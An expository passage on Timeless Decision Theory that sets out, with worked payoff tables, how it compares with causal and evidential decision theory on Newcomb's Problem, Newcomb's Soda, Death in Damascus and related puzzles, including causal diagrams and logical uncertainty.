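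Yudkowsky thinks it is better still not to need resolve, which takes effort and has to come before the Predictor examines the agent. If the Predictor examines a causal reasoner before she has heard of the game, she has no chance to resolve to take one box, so she will take both. Gloria works out her choice on the spot and takes only one.

### Newcomb's Soda

EDT avoids this trouble in Newcomb's Problem but has a matching fault in Newcomb's Soda, a problem Yudkowsky devised to show it. In a clinical trial, half the subjects are randomly assigned to drink a Chocolate Soda and half a Vanilla Soda, without knowing which they drank. The Chocolate Soda produces a strong but entirely subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda does the same for vanilla. Each subject then chooses chocolate or vanilla ice cream to eat. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000,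 and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

An evidential reasoner looking at the ice cream treats her choice as evidence about which soda she drank. If she binds herself to a flavor before the trial, her choice is not evidence about the later random assignment, so each soda has a probability of one half.

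| | Value of chocolate | Value of vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing in the moment | 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 | 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000 |
| Binding herself beforehand | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $501,000 |

Beforehand, the evidential reasoner would pay up to $1,000 to make sure she eats vanilla, but when she chooses, she prefers chocolate by $799,000. Eating chocolate can't change which soda she drank, and it costs her $1,000. A causal reasoner and Gloria choose vanilla both times. The tickle defence doesn't help the evidential reasoner, because the desire is subconscious.

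Yudkowsky put both problems, with the same 90% figures, to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's Problem. One took both boxes and vanilla. The other three took one box and vanilla, although one of them first said chocolate. He admits that the sample is tiny, but it shows that some people choose one box and vanilla.

Nozick's compromise, a weighted mix of evidential and causal value, cannot account for those three friends' answers. Choosing chocolate has an evidential gain of $799,000 and a causal loss of $1,000, and the figures for taking one box are the same, so anyone who gives evidential value enough weight to take one box must also eat chocolate. Each of the friends' answers is the choice a person would want to bind herself to beforehand.

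### Whether the preference really reverses

Causal theorists can deny that CDT is dynamically inconsistent. Ulysses fears that he will come to want something he does not want now. A causal reasoner has no such fear, since she always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing. She binds herself on Monday to influence the Predictor, just as Column binds himself to influence Row. On Monday, deciding to take one box causes her to take it and causes the Predictor to fill it. On Wednesday, the decision has only the first effect. Judging the two decisions differently is no more inconsistent than buying fire insurance before a fire but not after it.

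The gunman's fees support this reply, because the causal reasoner's first $100 bought her a good chance of a full box, whereas the two pennies in the Allais game bought the player nothing.

Yudkowsky answers that we should look at what agents end up with. He calls a problem *time-invariant* if an agent who performs a given act gets the same outcome whenever she decided on it. Newcomb's Problem is time-invariant because the Predictor forecasts people who decide on the spot just as accurately as people who resolved in advance, so one-boxers of both kinds leave with the same money. If an agent still has to pay to decide early in a time-invariant problem, he argues, something must be wrong with how she decides late. McClennen's game may not be time-invariant, since Row might be unable to see a purely mental resolution and Column might have to pay for a visible one.

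The causal theorist will object that the early decider causes the box to be full, while the late decider merely finds it full. An evidential theorist can defend her choice in the soda problem in the same way. Choosing vanilla early and choosing it late lead to the same payoff, but they give her different news, and she cares about news. Yudkowsky thinks we must accept both excuses or neither. A causal theorist can reply that causal differences matter to a choice and differences in news do not. This reply is consistent, but it assumes CDT, so it cannot persuade someone who does not already accept CDT.

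Yudkowsky concedes that much depends on defining time-invariance by outcomes, and he later defends the definition by appealing to reflection. Suppose an agent is choosing an algorithm for her future self and cares only about what it will earn. She will regard two algorithms as equally good if they always earn the same, even if one decides at seven o'clock and the other at eight. She also won't care about the causal or evidential relations inside the algorithms.

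The charge of reflective inconsistency remains even if the charge of dynamic inconsistency fails, and some causal theorists accept the facts behind it. In his 1999 book on CDT, James Joyce imagines a two-boxer called Rachel and a one-boxer called Irene. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, because then she would be rich. Joyce thinks she is wishing for Irene's options rather than approving of Irene's choice, and that Rachel was right to take the thousand given the options she had.

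Yudkowsky replies that Rachel's wish concerns only how Irene decides. She does not want Irene's genes or upbringing, and she doesn't mind which reasoning leads her to take one box. In the chewing-gum problem, by contrast, a chewer with the harmful gene may envy people without it but does not wish she decided differently. Rachel's wish fits the definition of reflective inconsistency, though Joyce can accept this and still deny that reflective inconsistency is a fault.

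Yudkowsky also describes a case in which a causal reasoner would pay to remain ignorant. In 90% of games the Predictor fills the box according to his forecast, and in the other 10% he waits to see what the agent does before deciding whether to fill it. If she doesn't know which kind of game she is in, taking one box has a 10% chance of causing her to win $1,000,000. A causal reasoner values that chance at $100,000, far more than the visible $1,000, so she takes one box. If the Predictor never makes a mistake, she always receives the million.

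Suppose that, before the Predictor acts, a friend offers to tell her which kind of game it is. If she hears that he will use a forecast, she will take both boxes and get $1,000, and if she hears that he will wait, she will take one and get $1,000,000. She therefore expects 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,900 on average if her friend tells her, and $1,000,000 if not, so she should be willing to pay up to $899,100 to stop her friend from telling her. Yudkowsky considers this a terrible sign in a decision theory. A causal theorist can say that ignorance is often useful when other people respond to what we are going to do, and that she is paying to influence the Predictor. Gloria would pay nothing, because she would take one box whatever her friend told her.

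### What a self-modifying causal reasoner becomes

Yudkowsky considers which decision algorithm a causal reasoner would choose if she could rewrite her own. His example is Reena, a resolute causal reasoner who expects to meet problems like Newcomb's without warning. She cannot plan a particular act for each one, but she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in any decision-determined problem. She and Gloria already agree in action-determined problems, so this resolution makes her decide as Gloria does in both kinds of problem.

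This seems to show that CDT recommends replacing itself with something very like TDT, at least to an agent who doesn't value being a causal reasoner. However, Reena chooses the rewrite for its effects, and it cannot affect a forecast that someone has already made. Suppose one Predictor examines her on Monday, she rewrites herself on Tuesday, and a second Predictor examines her on Wednesday. On Friday she will face boxes from both, and each Predictor is 90% accurate about what she will do then.

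| | Boxes from Monday's Predictor | Boxes from Wednesday's Predictor | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoner, not rewritten | Takes both: $101,000 | Takes both: $101,000 | $202,000 |
| The rewrite a causal reasoner prefers on Tuesday | Takes both: $101,000 | Takes one: $900,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Gloria | Takes one: $900,000 | Takes one: $900,000 | $1,800,000 |

Suppose an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can rewrite her own decision rule on Tuesday. Monday's Predictor has already either filled his box or left it empty, so a rule to take only that box would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. Wednesday's Predictor has not yet made his prediction, so adopting the same rule for him would cause him to fill the box. She therefore designs a successor that takes account of a correlation between its choices and other people's actions only if the correlation forms after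 the rewrite. It treats earlier correlations as CDT does. The successor would be the same as Gloria only if no relevant prediction had been made before the rewrite.

Yudkowsky concludes only that a self-modifying causal reasoner will choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems". One of his examples shows the limit. A black hole is approaching Earth, and the opaque box may contain a device that can deflect it. A causal reasoner must choose on humanity's behalf, and a one-boxer begs her to change her algorithm. She agrees that it would have been better to change it in advance, and even that it would have been better to be someone who changes it at the last moment. But the Predictor has already gone, so she thinks it is too late for either. Yudkowsky remarks that the one-boxer needs to reach her before the Predictor does.

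A defender of TDT can also complain that the successor's choices depend on an arbitrary date. Suppose two identical causal reasoners rewrite themselves, one on Tuesday and the other on Thursday, and the Predictor examines both on Wednesday. On Friday the first takes one box and the second takes both, though they want the same thing and know the same facts about how the Predictor works. A causal theorist can answer that the date is not arbitrary, because it determines what each of them could still influence. Either way, a causal reasoner can agree that she ought to replace her algorithm without agreeing that she ought to adopt TDT.

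### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's Problem a causal reasoner at least knows what to do once the boxes are in front of her. In the case known as Death in Damascus, reaching a conclusion gives her a reason to abandon it. A traveller meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. Death has already chosen which city to visit, using a 90% accurate forecast of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000. If *a* is her credence that Death will be in Aleppo, the causal values are:

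- Staying in Damascus: 1,000,000*a*
- Going to Aleppo: 1,000,000(1 − *a*) − 1,000

If she is sure she will stay, *a* is 0.1. Staying is then worth $100,000 and going is worth $899,000, so she should go. But once she is sure she will go, *a* is 0.9. Staying is then worth $900,000 and going is worth $99,000, so she should stay.

A causal theorist might tell her to keep deliberating until her credence settles at a value that makes the two acts equally good. At that value, *a* = 0.4995, each act has a causal value of $499,500, and she may do either. But Death still finds her nine times out of ten, so her actual expected payoff is about $100,000.

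Gloria compares decision-types. Travellers who stay and travellers who go both survive one time in ten, which is worth $100,000, but those who go also pay for the journey, which leaves $99,000. So Gloria stays in Damascus. She expects Death to be there too but does not take this as a reason to leave, because if she were the type to leave, Death would probably be in Aleppo.

The two approaches differ more sharply if someone offers to sell the traveller a coin that Death cannot predict. Letting the coin choose the city would raise her chance of survival to one half and cost an average of $500 in travel, so that option is worth $499,500. Gloria would pay up to $399,500 for the coin. A causal reasoner who has settled at the balance point already values each city at $499,500, so she would pay nothing for it. Before Death made the forecast, she would have paid almost as much as Gloria, because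 owning the coin would then have improved her chance of survival.

Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, considers the idea that a choice is irrational if it leads to this sort of regret. According to the principle, it is irrational to make a decision if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret not deciding otherwise. This gives an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, since someone who has just decided on one box will regret leaving the visible money, while someone who has decided on both has nothing to regret.

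Pruss then describes a case with the same structure as Death in Damascus. There are two opaque boxes, and the agent may take only one. A predictor has put $1,000 in the box he expected her not to take. If he is right 60% of the time about each choice, there is a 60% chance that the money is in the box she doesn't choose, whichever one she takes. She will regret either decision as soon as she makes it. The case is realistic, because the predictor need only do better than chance, and a friend might manage that. Either both choices are irrational or the principle is false, and Pruss is inclined to think that it is false.

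He suggests the weaker principle that learning you have *rationally* made a decision never rationally requires you to regret it. This fits the two-box case if neither choice there is rational or irrational. In Newcomb's Problem, the weaker principle implies that taking one box is not rational, but no longer implies that taking both is rational.

A one-boxer can reject even this weaker conclusion. She would regret leaving the visible $1,000 only if she thought the opaque box would still have been full had she decided to take both. Gloria instead thinks that deciding to take both would have made her the type of agent for whom the Predictor leaves the box empty, so she has no regret. Whether a one-boxer ought to feel regret therefore depends on what she should hold fixed when she imagines deciding differently, and the two sides already disagree about that.

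### Whether endorsing oneself is a sign of rationality

Gloria never wishes for a different algorithm in decision-determined problems that she fully understands. This alone doesn't show that her algorithm is good, because some very bad reasoners also approve of their own. Suppose an agent always takes the first option in alphabetical order. Given a choice between "alphabetical decision theory", "causal decision theory" and "evidential decision theory", this agent picks alphabetical decision theory, so she is consistent under reflection.

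A causal reasoner can also be consistent in a way that Yudkowsky calls trivial. He recalls that Isaac Asimov said he would take only the box with the visible $1,000. Someone with that kind of pride might value clear causal thinking above any sum of money and refuse to change even before the Predictor arrives. He would never wish for another algorithm, but only because he had decided in advance to value the one he has.

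Wanting a different algorithm does not always show a fault in an agent, as the parent in the Alphabetical Box problem illustrates. Yudkowsky therefore counts this wish against an agent only under certain conditions. The problem must be fair, in the sense that its payoffs depend on the agent's decisions and not on the algorithm behind them. The agent must also do worse than others in the long run, not just through bad luck, and she must be able to foresee this. A causal reasoner who expects Newcomb's Problem meets all these conditions, though a causal theorist who thinks the problem unfair will deny that the first is met.

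Yudkowsky uses another imaginary agent, Abby, to argue that we can sometimes correct our standards from within. Abby chooses sensibly except when she has exactly four options, in which case she takes the one that comes first alphabetically. Offered a fifty percent chance of $1,000, a ninety percent chance of $10,000, a ten percent chance of $10 and an eight percent chance of $100, she takes the eight percent chance, worth $8 on average, because "eight" comes first. If we remove the ten percent chance of $10, which nobody would want, she has three options and chooses the ninety percent chance of $10,000, worth $9,000 on average.

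Taking the eight percent chance feels right to Abby, and any other choice feels absurd. But she also believes that extra options should not harm an agent who chooses wisely, and she sees that an extra option has just cost her nearly $9,000. If she compares her current algorithm with one that lacks the four-option rule, she has only two options, so she chooses well and drops the rule. If she compares four algorithms at once, the rule may affect that choice too.

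In Yudkowsky's view, a causal reasoner has a similar blind spot about anything she does after the Predictor has moved. She too does worse for having an extra option, since she would be richer if she could not take both boxes. If she realizes this before the Predictor moves, she can change her algorithm. Afterwards, she concludes that it is too late to change it, by the same reasoning that leads her to take both boxes.

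The comparison will not persuade every causal theorist. The only thing in favor of Abby's rule is how it feels to her, whereas the causal reasoner can defend hers by saying that nobody should act as if she controls what she cannot affect. Yudkowsky admits that this principle is appealing. He also says that two people could agree on everything CDT recommends, including the early rewrite, and still make different choices in front of the boxes. To answer the causal reasoner, he looks for a general theory that agrees with CDT in action-determined problems and with Gloria in decision-determined ones, and whose principles are attractive apart from the money people earn by following them.

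## Treating a decision as the output of a computation

Yudkowsky builds this theory on causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect. EDT and CDT can also use these diagrams. TDT adds nodes that stand for the results of computations nobody has finished yet, and it treats the agent's decision as one of these results.

### Causal diagrams and interventions

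In a causal diagram, each node stands for a variable, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect how wet a sidewalk is, which affects how slippery it is.

A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it. To use the diagram, we need the probability of each node's values given the values of its parents. The product of these is the probability of a complete state of affairs:

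P(season, rain, sprinkler, wetness, slipperiness) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wetness | rain, sprinkler) × P(slipperiness | wetness)

Yudkowsky supposes a 25% chance that it is summer, an 80% chance of no rain in summer, and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on in summer. If the sprinkler is on and there is no rain, the sidewalk is damp with probability 99%, and a damp sidewalk is treacherous with probability 80%. The chance of all five together is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 4.8%.

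The diagram has no arrow from the season to slipperiness, so once we know how wet the sidewalk is, also knowing the season doesn't help us predict how slippery it is. Wetness *screens off* the season from slipperiness. If summer sidewalks turned out to be more slippery than equally wet winter ones, the diagram would be wrong.

Seeing that a sidewalk is wet provides evidence of rain, but making it wet does not. Suppose there is a 20% chance of rain and an independent 30% chance that the sprinkler is on, and the sidewalk is wet exactly when at least one of these happens. The sidewalk is wet 44% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). Someone who sees it wet should raise her probability of rain from 20% to 20/44, or about 45%. Someone who empties a bucket over it also sees a wet sidewalk, but her probability of rain should stay at 20%.

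Pearl represents emptying the bucket as an *intervention*. To set a variable to some value, we delete the arrows into it, fix it at that value, and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. He writes this operation as "do". In this example, P(rain | wet) is 45% and P(rain | do(wet)) is 20%.

EDT weighs outcomes by P(outcome | act), and CDT weighs them by P(outcome | do(act)). For Newcomb's Problem, a causal theorist draws arrows from the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m. to her act at 8 a.m. and to the Predictor's forecast, which determines the contents of the box. This common cause explains why people who take one box usually find it full. To evaluate an act, the theorist cuts the arrow into it, so the act carries no information about the box. The theorist therefore uses the same credence *q* that the box is full for both acts.

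### When a diagram leaves something out

Each variable depends on its parents and on a background term, which covers everything the diagram omits. The diagram gives correct probabilities only if these background terms are independent of each other. This requirement is the *Markov condition*.

A diagram can easily leave out a common cause and make related quantities look independent. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends one slip to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. In each place, a colleague rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. If the diagram shows only the colleagues' dice and sums, the two sums look independent. But if the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in both envelopes is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune cannot be 4.

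We can repair the diagram by adding a node for the number in the envelopes, with an arrow to each sum. An observer who has seen that number and both local dice learns nothing new about either sum from seeing the other.

### Two calculators and one unfinished sum

Suppose a calculator in each place is set to multiply 678 by 987 and show the answer at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. No signal could pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines, transistor by transistor, and knows that they work. She has not done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 50%.

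An ordinary causal diagram might trace both calculators back to the factory that made them. This does not help, because she already knows the complete physical state of each machine, which screens off the factory. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, derives the result for a similar pair of machines. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their physical states and *o*₁ and *o*₂ are their outputs, then

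P(*o*₁, *o*₂ | *s*₁, *s*₂) = P(*o*₁ | *s*₁) × P(*o*₂ | *s*₂)

The diagram therefore gives a 25% probability to each of the four combinations, including the two in which the screens disagree. Anyone who bet on these figures would lose money. According to the diagram, a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 is worth $25, but a sensible person would not pay ten cents for it. A ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168 would have a 75% chance of winning and be worth about $1.58, but it is actually certain to win, so $2 is a good price.

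The observer knows all the physical facts and is uncertain only about the result of the multiplication, which logic already determines. This *logical uncertainty* applies to both screens, so Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The diagram then assigns a probability of 50% to each of the two cases in which the screens agree and zero to the others.

The two screens still need nodes of their own because, as Altair points out, one of the machines might have a faulty carry mechanism. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives an example with three calculators set to 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we conclude that 56,088 is probably right and expect to see it on a fourth calculator. We can't observe the result of the multiplication directly, but we can infer it from physical things that depend on it, as we infer any other hidden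 cause.

Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and cannot have a probability. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll already written down in a sealed envelope is just as fixed, and that people have to act on their ignorance of both. Suppose someone must choose between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. The second option kills 15 people out of 16, so a person who knows only that the product is one of two numbers should choose the first. (The product is in fact 669186. The choice is fatal, but it was still the better one given what the person knew.)

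He also warns against taking the new node too literally. It represents our ignorance, so someone who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need it. This ignorance behaves in the diagram just as ignorance of a common cause would, but the node does not stand for an abstract object that makes screens light up.

### Putting one's own decision in the diagram

Second, TDT treats the agent's decision as the result of a computation in the same sense. The computation takes in her beliefs and desires and outputs a choice.

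Part of the case for treating a decision as the output of a computation is that decisions have causes, a fact we often rely on. Medical researchers use coin flips to assign patients to treatments because they know their own choices would depend on how ill each patient looked. Yudkowsky also imagines a causal decision theorist, Bob, who watches a thousand games of Newcomb's Problem and easily infers what is in each box from what the player does. When his own turn comes, Bob removes the arrow leading into his act from his causal diagram and treats the box's contents as unrelated to his choice. His diagram of himself now differs from the one that worked for everyone else, and Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case.

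A causal theorist can answer that Bob isn't guilty of special pleading, since he would use the cut diagram to advise any other player and could use the uncut one to predict himself. Predicting a choice is a different task from recommending one. This answers the charge, but it leaves open where to cut the diagram when giving advice.

TDT cuts it in a different place, by the following procedure:

1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation, with a node for each unfinished computation whose result matters in more than one place.
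2. Find the node for the computation that is making this very decision, and call it D. Take as given whatever is known about how that computation starts out.
3. Set D to one of its possible outputs, cutting any arrows into it, and recompute everything downstream of it.
4. Do the same for every other possible output, and return the one with the highest expected utility.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* puts this into a formula. The agent should choose the act A that maximizes

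Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and □→ marks a counterfactual, as > did in Stalnaker's formula. This formula differs from CDT because the condition before the arrow is that the computation outputs the act, whereas Stalnaker's condition was that the agent performs it. "This computation" means the calculation in which the formula occurs. A technique from mathematical logic, due to Kurt Gödel, allows a formula to refer to itself in this way. The calculation only supposes each output in turn, so it does not have to find its own output by running itself, which would never end.

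The second step of the procedure treats influences such as genes and education as determining which person is deciding, and therefore which computation is running. The decision is that computation's output, and the person still has to work it out by deliberating.

Altair shows that the three theories use the same rule for expected utility and differ only in what they do to the diagram before applying it.

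| Theory | Change to the diagram before calculating |
|---|---|
| EDT | None |
| CDT | Cut the arrows into the agent's act |
| TDT | Add a node for the agent's decision algorithm, with arrows to her act and to anything else that runs the same algorithm, then cut the arrows into this node |

Altair therefore regards TDT as an addition to CDT. TDT also has the two features that Yudkowsky wanted. In an action-determined problem, D affects the payoff only through the act, so cutting the diagram at D gives the same result as cutting it at the act, and TDT agrees with CDT. In a decision-determined problem, the value of D is the agent's decision-type. Setting D to each value produces the table of decision-types and average payoffs from which Gloria chooses.

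### Newcomb's Problem with the new node

The simplest Predictor for this purpose copies the agent's mind. Suppose Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. The Predictor copies him just after 7 a.m., lets the copy face the two boxes, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that one. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. As with the calculators, Andy's state at 7 a.m. does not screen off the copy's choice from his own, since someone could know that state completely without having worked out what he will decide.

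The diagram therefore has a node D for the output of Andy's decision computation. Arrows run from D to the forecast, from the forecast to the contents of the box, and from D to Andy's act at 8 a.m. His payoff depends on the act and the contents.

A Predictor need not repeat Andy's reasoning step by step. The mathematician Gauss, told as a schoolboy to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, found the answer, 5050, by a shortcut. If the Predictor's method is good but fallible, Yudkowsky keeps the arrow from D to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. For a 90% accurate Predictor, the calculation is:

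| | D is set to "take one box" | D is set to "take both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Andy's act | Takes only the opaque box | Takes both boxes |
| Chance that the Predictor forecast one-boxing | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the opaque box is full | 90% | 10% |
| Expected payoff | 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 | 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000 |

Andy takes one box. No arrow in the diagram runs from his act to the forecast, since both depend on D.

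The arrow points from the computation to the forecast because changing how Andy decides would change the Predictor's forecast, while changing the forecast would not change how Andy decides. Yudkowsky admits that this treatment of fallible predictions is somewhat ad hoc. He suspects that such diagrams, which suit physical mechanisms, are not the right tool for related pieces of mathematics.

### Why the gene does not move

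TDT gives the same values as EDT in Newcomb's Problem, so the chewing-gum problem has to show that it is a different theory. The gene CGTA has one arrow to throat abscesses and another to whatever in people inclines them to chew. Chewing has its own arrow to abscesses, since it helps to prevent them. When the agent sets D to "chew" or "don't chew", she recomputes the act and the risk of abscesses. Nothing runs from D to the gene, so her credence that she has it is the same in both calculations. If it is 50%, her chance of death is:

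- Chewing: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%
- Not chewing: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

She chews the gum, as a causal reasoner would. An evidential reasoner assigns the gene a different probability depending on whether she chews, so she compares the earlier figures of 85% and 15% and avoids the gum.

Someone might object that the gene affects how people decide, so a decision computation is tied to the gene just as it is to the Predictor's forecast. Yudkowsky first notes that the correlation would disappear among people who reason well. If everyone who had read the second study followed CDT, they would all chew whether or not they had the gene, so chewing would no longer be a sign of it.

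To keep the correlation, he imagines that people without the gene run an evidential computation, which outputs "avoid gum", while people with the gene run another computation, X, which outputs "chew". The gene affects which computation a person runs, but not what either computation outputs. Similarly, choosing one calculator program over another doesn't change the answer either program gives.

A man named Louie does not know which computation he runs. If he finds himself chewing gum, he will conclude that he probably has the gene. But suppose X had output "avoid gum". Everyone with the gene would then avoid gum, so avoiding it would not be a sign of lacking the gene. They would still have the gene, and 99% of them would die instead of 89%. An evidential reasoner who runs X and thinks "if I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that X gives one answer for her and another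 for every other carrier. In Yudkowsky's view, this is like imagining that two working calculators give different answers to the same multiplication problem.

A follower of TDT therefore has to know how the Predictor makes his forecasts as well as how often they are right. Suppose a Predictor reaches 90% accuracy by testing people for a gene that inclines them to take one box. An evidential reasoner would still calculate an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But the forecast would depend on the gene and not on D, so a follower of TDT would use the same credence that the million is there for both choices, and would take both boxes.

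### The termite letter

In another of Arbital's problems, a follower of TDT ignores a correlation even though a good predictor is responsible for it. The owner of an apartment building receives a letter from a man known to be truthful and very good at predicting people. If the building has termites, repairs will cost her about $1,000,000. He asks her to send him $1,000 and tells her that either the building has termites or he predicted that she would send the money, but not both.

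An evidential reasoner pays, because if she sends the money, he almost certainly predicted it, so the building has no termites and she has lost only $1,000. If she refuses, he almost certainly predicted that, so the building has termites and she faces a $1,000,000 bill.

In the TDT diagram, arrows run from D to the owner's reply and the sender's prediction, but not to the termites, whose presence does not depend on D. The letter depends on both the prediction and the termites, because the sender is honest and can write it only if exactly one of his two statements is true.

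Two independent causes become correlated once we observe an effect that they share. On a summer day, the absence of rain tells us nothing about the sprinkler. But if we also see that the sidewalk is wet, it tells us that the sprinkler is probably on. In the same way, the owner's reply is informative about termites only because she has the letter. If her credence in termites after reading it is *t*, it stays at *t* whichever way she sets D:

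- Paying: an expected loss of 1,000,000*t* + 1,000
- Refusing: an expected loss of 1,000,000*t*

She refuses, and so does a causal reasoner. Arbital reaches the same answer using the method of TDT's successors, which compares owners who always pay with owners who never do. Suppose one building in a hundred has termites, and the sender writes whenever he can do so honestly and expects to be paid. Owners who pay lose an average of $10,000 to termites and another $990 to the sender, who writes to them whenever they have no termites. Owners who refuse are just as likely to have termites, but the sender has no reason to write to them.

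Newcomb's Problem is different because the Predictor's forecast determines whether he fills the box. The man who sends the letter only chooses whom to write to and doesn't put termites in anyone's building.

### What deliberation determines

D is the answer to a fully specified question, like the product of 678 and 987, and it is the same whenever anyone works it out. It affects a forecast at 7 a.m. and an act at 8 a.m., but it is not an event at either time. This is why Yudkowsky calls the theory timeless.

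It follows that an agent with given beliefs, wants and methods can reach only one decision. Every other option she considers is logically impossible, but she can't tell which ones are until she has decided. Yudkowsky accepts that deciding involves imagining impossible worlds, but he criticizes causal reasoners for imagining worlds they could already recognize as impossible, in which the same computation gives one answer to the Predictor and another to the agent. A follower of TDT imagines only outputs that might, for all she knows, be the real one. Working out what would follow from an output that never occurs is a separate hard problem.

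According to Arbital, the causal theorist can reply that she is imagining a different physical act and is not thinking about algorithms at all. In the world she imagines, the same computation need not give two different answers if something interferes between its output and her hand.

Yudkowsky thinks deliberation matters even if only one decision is possible, because the agent is part of the physical world and physics settles her decision by way of her deliberation. He thinks the worry that deliberating is pointless comes from picturing the agent and the laws of physics as rival causes, so that whatever physics settles is no longer up to her. He contrasts our situation with a world in which an alien author has written a novel and forces living people to act it out. If Hitler refused to start the war, hidden machines would make him start it or find another German to do so. People's choices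 would make no difference to the story in that world, but as far as anyone knows, ours contains no such machines.

He also proposes that decision theorists say that choices *determine* outcomes, rather than *change* them. An egg that is whole at 7 a.m. and broken at 8 a.m. has changed. But the amount of money an agent will have tomorrow only ever has one value, which her decision determines. The decision itself also only ever has one value, so it is determined rather than changed.

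In 1974, Martin Gardner published a version of Newcomb's Problem in *Scientific American* in which the second box is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a very large number on it. The agent wins $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but she cannot test whether it is. The Predictor wrote a prime number if and only if he expected her to take only that box. Gardner remarked that obviously nobody can turn a composite number into a prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either. He thinks the important point is that the agent's decision determines which number the Predictor chose to write.

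A causal theorist can accept that physics is deterministic, and even stop speaking of change, without giving up CDT. She can say that an act still causes later events but no earlier ones.

### Facts about the past

Gary Drescher, who defended similar ideas in his 2006 book *Good and Real*, describes a case in which a present act seems to settle something about the past. The case assumes that physics is deterministic and concerns the statement that the state of the universe a billion years ago would lead, under the laws of nature, to a certain woman raising her hand today. The statement is true if she raises her hand and false if she doesn't. Arbital compares this to Newcomb's Problem, where what an agent will decide tomorrow is already a fact about her today, and she will settle it tomorrow by deciding.

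Critics deny that this is control. In a passage that Arbital quotes, James Joyce has his two-boxer, Rachel, say that nothing she can do now will change her type, so she has no reason to pass up the extra $1,000. A critic can add that Drescher's statement is about the past only in its wording. Its truth depends on today because it describes the ancient universe by what happens today, whereas whether a box contains money is not a fact of that sort.

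A defender of TDT will say that the money depends on a fact of that sort, namely what Rachel will decide. The critic can answer that the Predictor examined the state of her brain at 7 a.m., which was already a physical fact when she began to choose. That state is a cause of both her decision and the forecast. The critic thinks that saying she controls the state because her decision follows from it confuses being able to infer something with being able to affect it.

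Drescher's example refutes the claim that no truth about the past can depend on what we do now, but it does not show that the contents of the box depend on what we do now in a way that should guide choice. Arbital allows that the word "control" can be dropped, leaving only the claim that TDT takes into account everything that depends on the computation's output. Yudkowsky called this property determinative symmetry, and a causal theorist has already declined to treat it as a requirement.

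### Trying the other choice once

Yudkowsky also argues that TDT's expectations are the only ones an agent can test by trying a different choice and seeing what happens. Suppose the Predictor never errs. A causal reasoner who always takes both boxes believes that if she took only the opaque one, she would get nothing. But if she tries it once, out of curiosity, the Predictor will have foreseen that, and she will find $1,000,000.

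The causal theorist can propose a different experiment, in which an outside force that the Predictor did not foresee presses the "one box" button for her. The box will then be empty, as she expected. As in Greene's comparison with drug trials, the result depends on what the experiment varies, in this case either her decision or only her act. Yudkowsky concedes that no observation can strictly decide between the theories, because they agree about the result of the choice an agent makes and disagree only about the results of choices she does not make.

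He adds that a causal reasoner can misjudge the payoff of even the choice she makes. Suppose 63 of the last 100 opaque boxes were full, and while she deliberates she gives 63% credence to hers being full. A third button lets her take both boxes and also bet $100 that the opaque box is full, which returns $500 if she is right. She values the bet at 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215 and presses that button. The Predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty, and she leaves with $900 instead of $1,000. On Yudkowsky's account, she can avoid this only if she knows beforehand that she will take both boxes and lowers her credence accordingly.

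### How the theory developed

Yudkowsky was using TDT before he described it. In 2008 he published a series of posts about free will and an essay on Newcomb's Problem and the regret of rationality, and he later said that what he had written about choice and determinism was based on TDT. In 2009 Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) that year, asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky replied with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which an informed reader could reconstruct the rest of the theory.

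The 2010 paper supplies most of the argument. In it, Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm to justify some extra steps first, but he never presents the algorithm. Altair, a research fellow at the institute that published the paper, wrote the shorter formal account. Altair also names a precedent in the work of the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who extended Pearl's diagrams with nodes for an agent's intentions and argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box.

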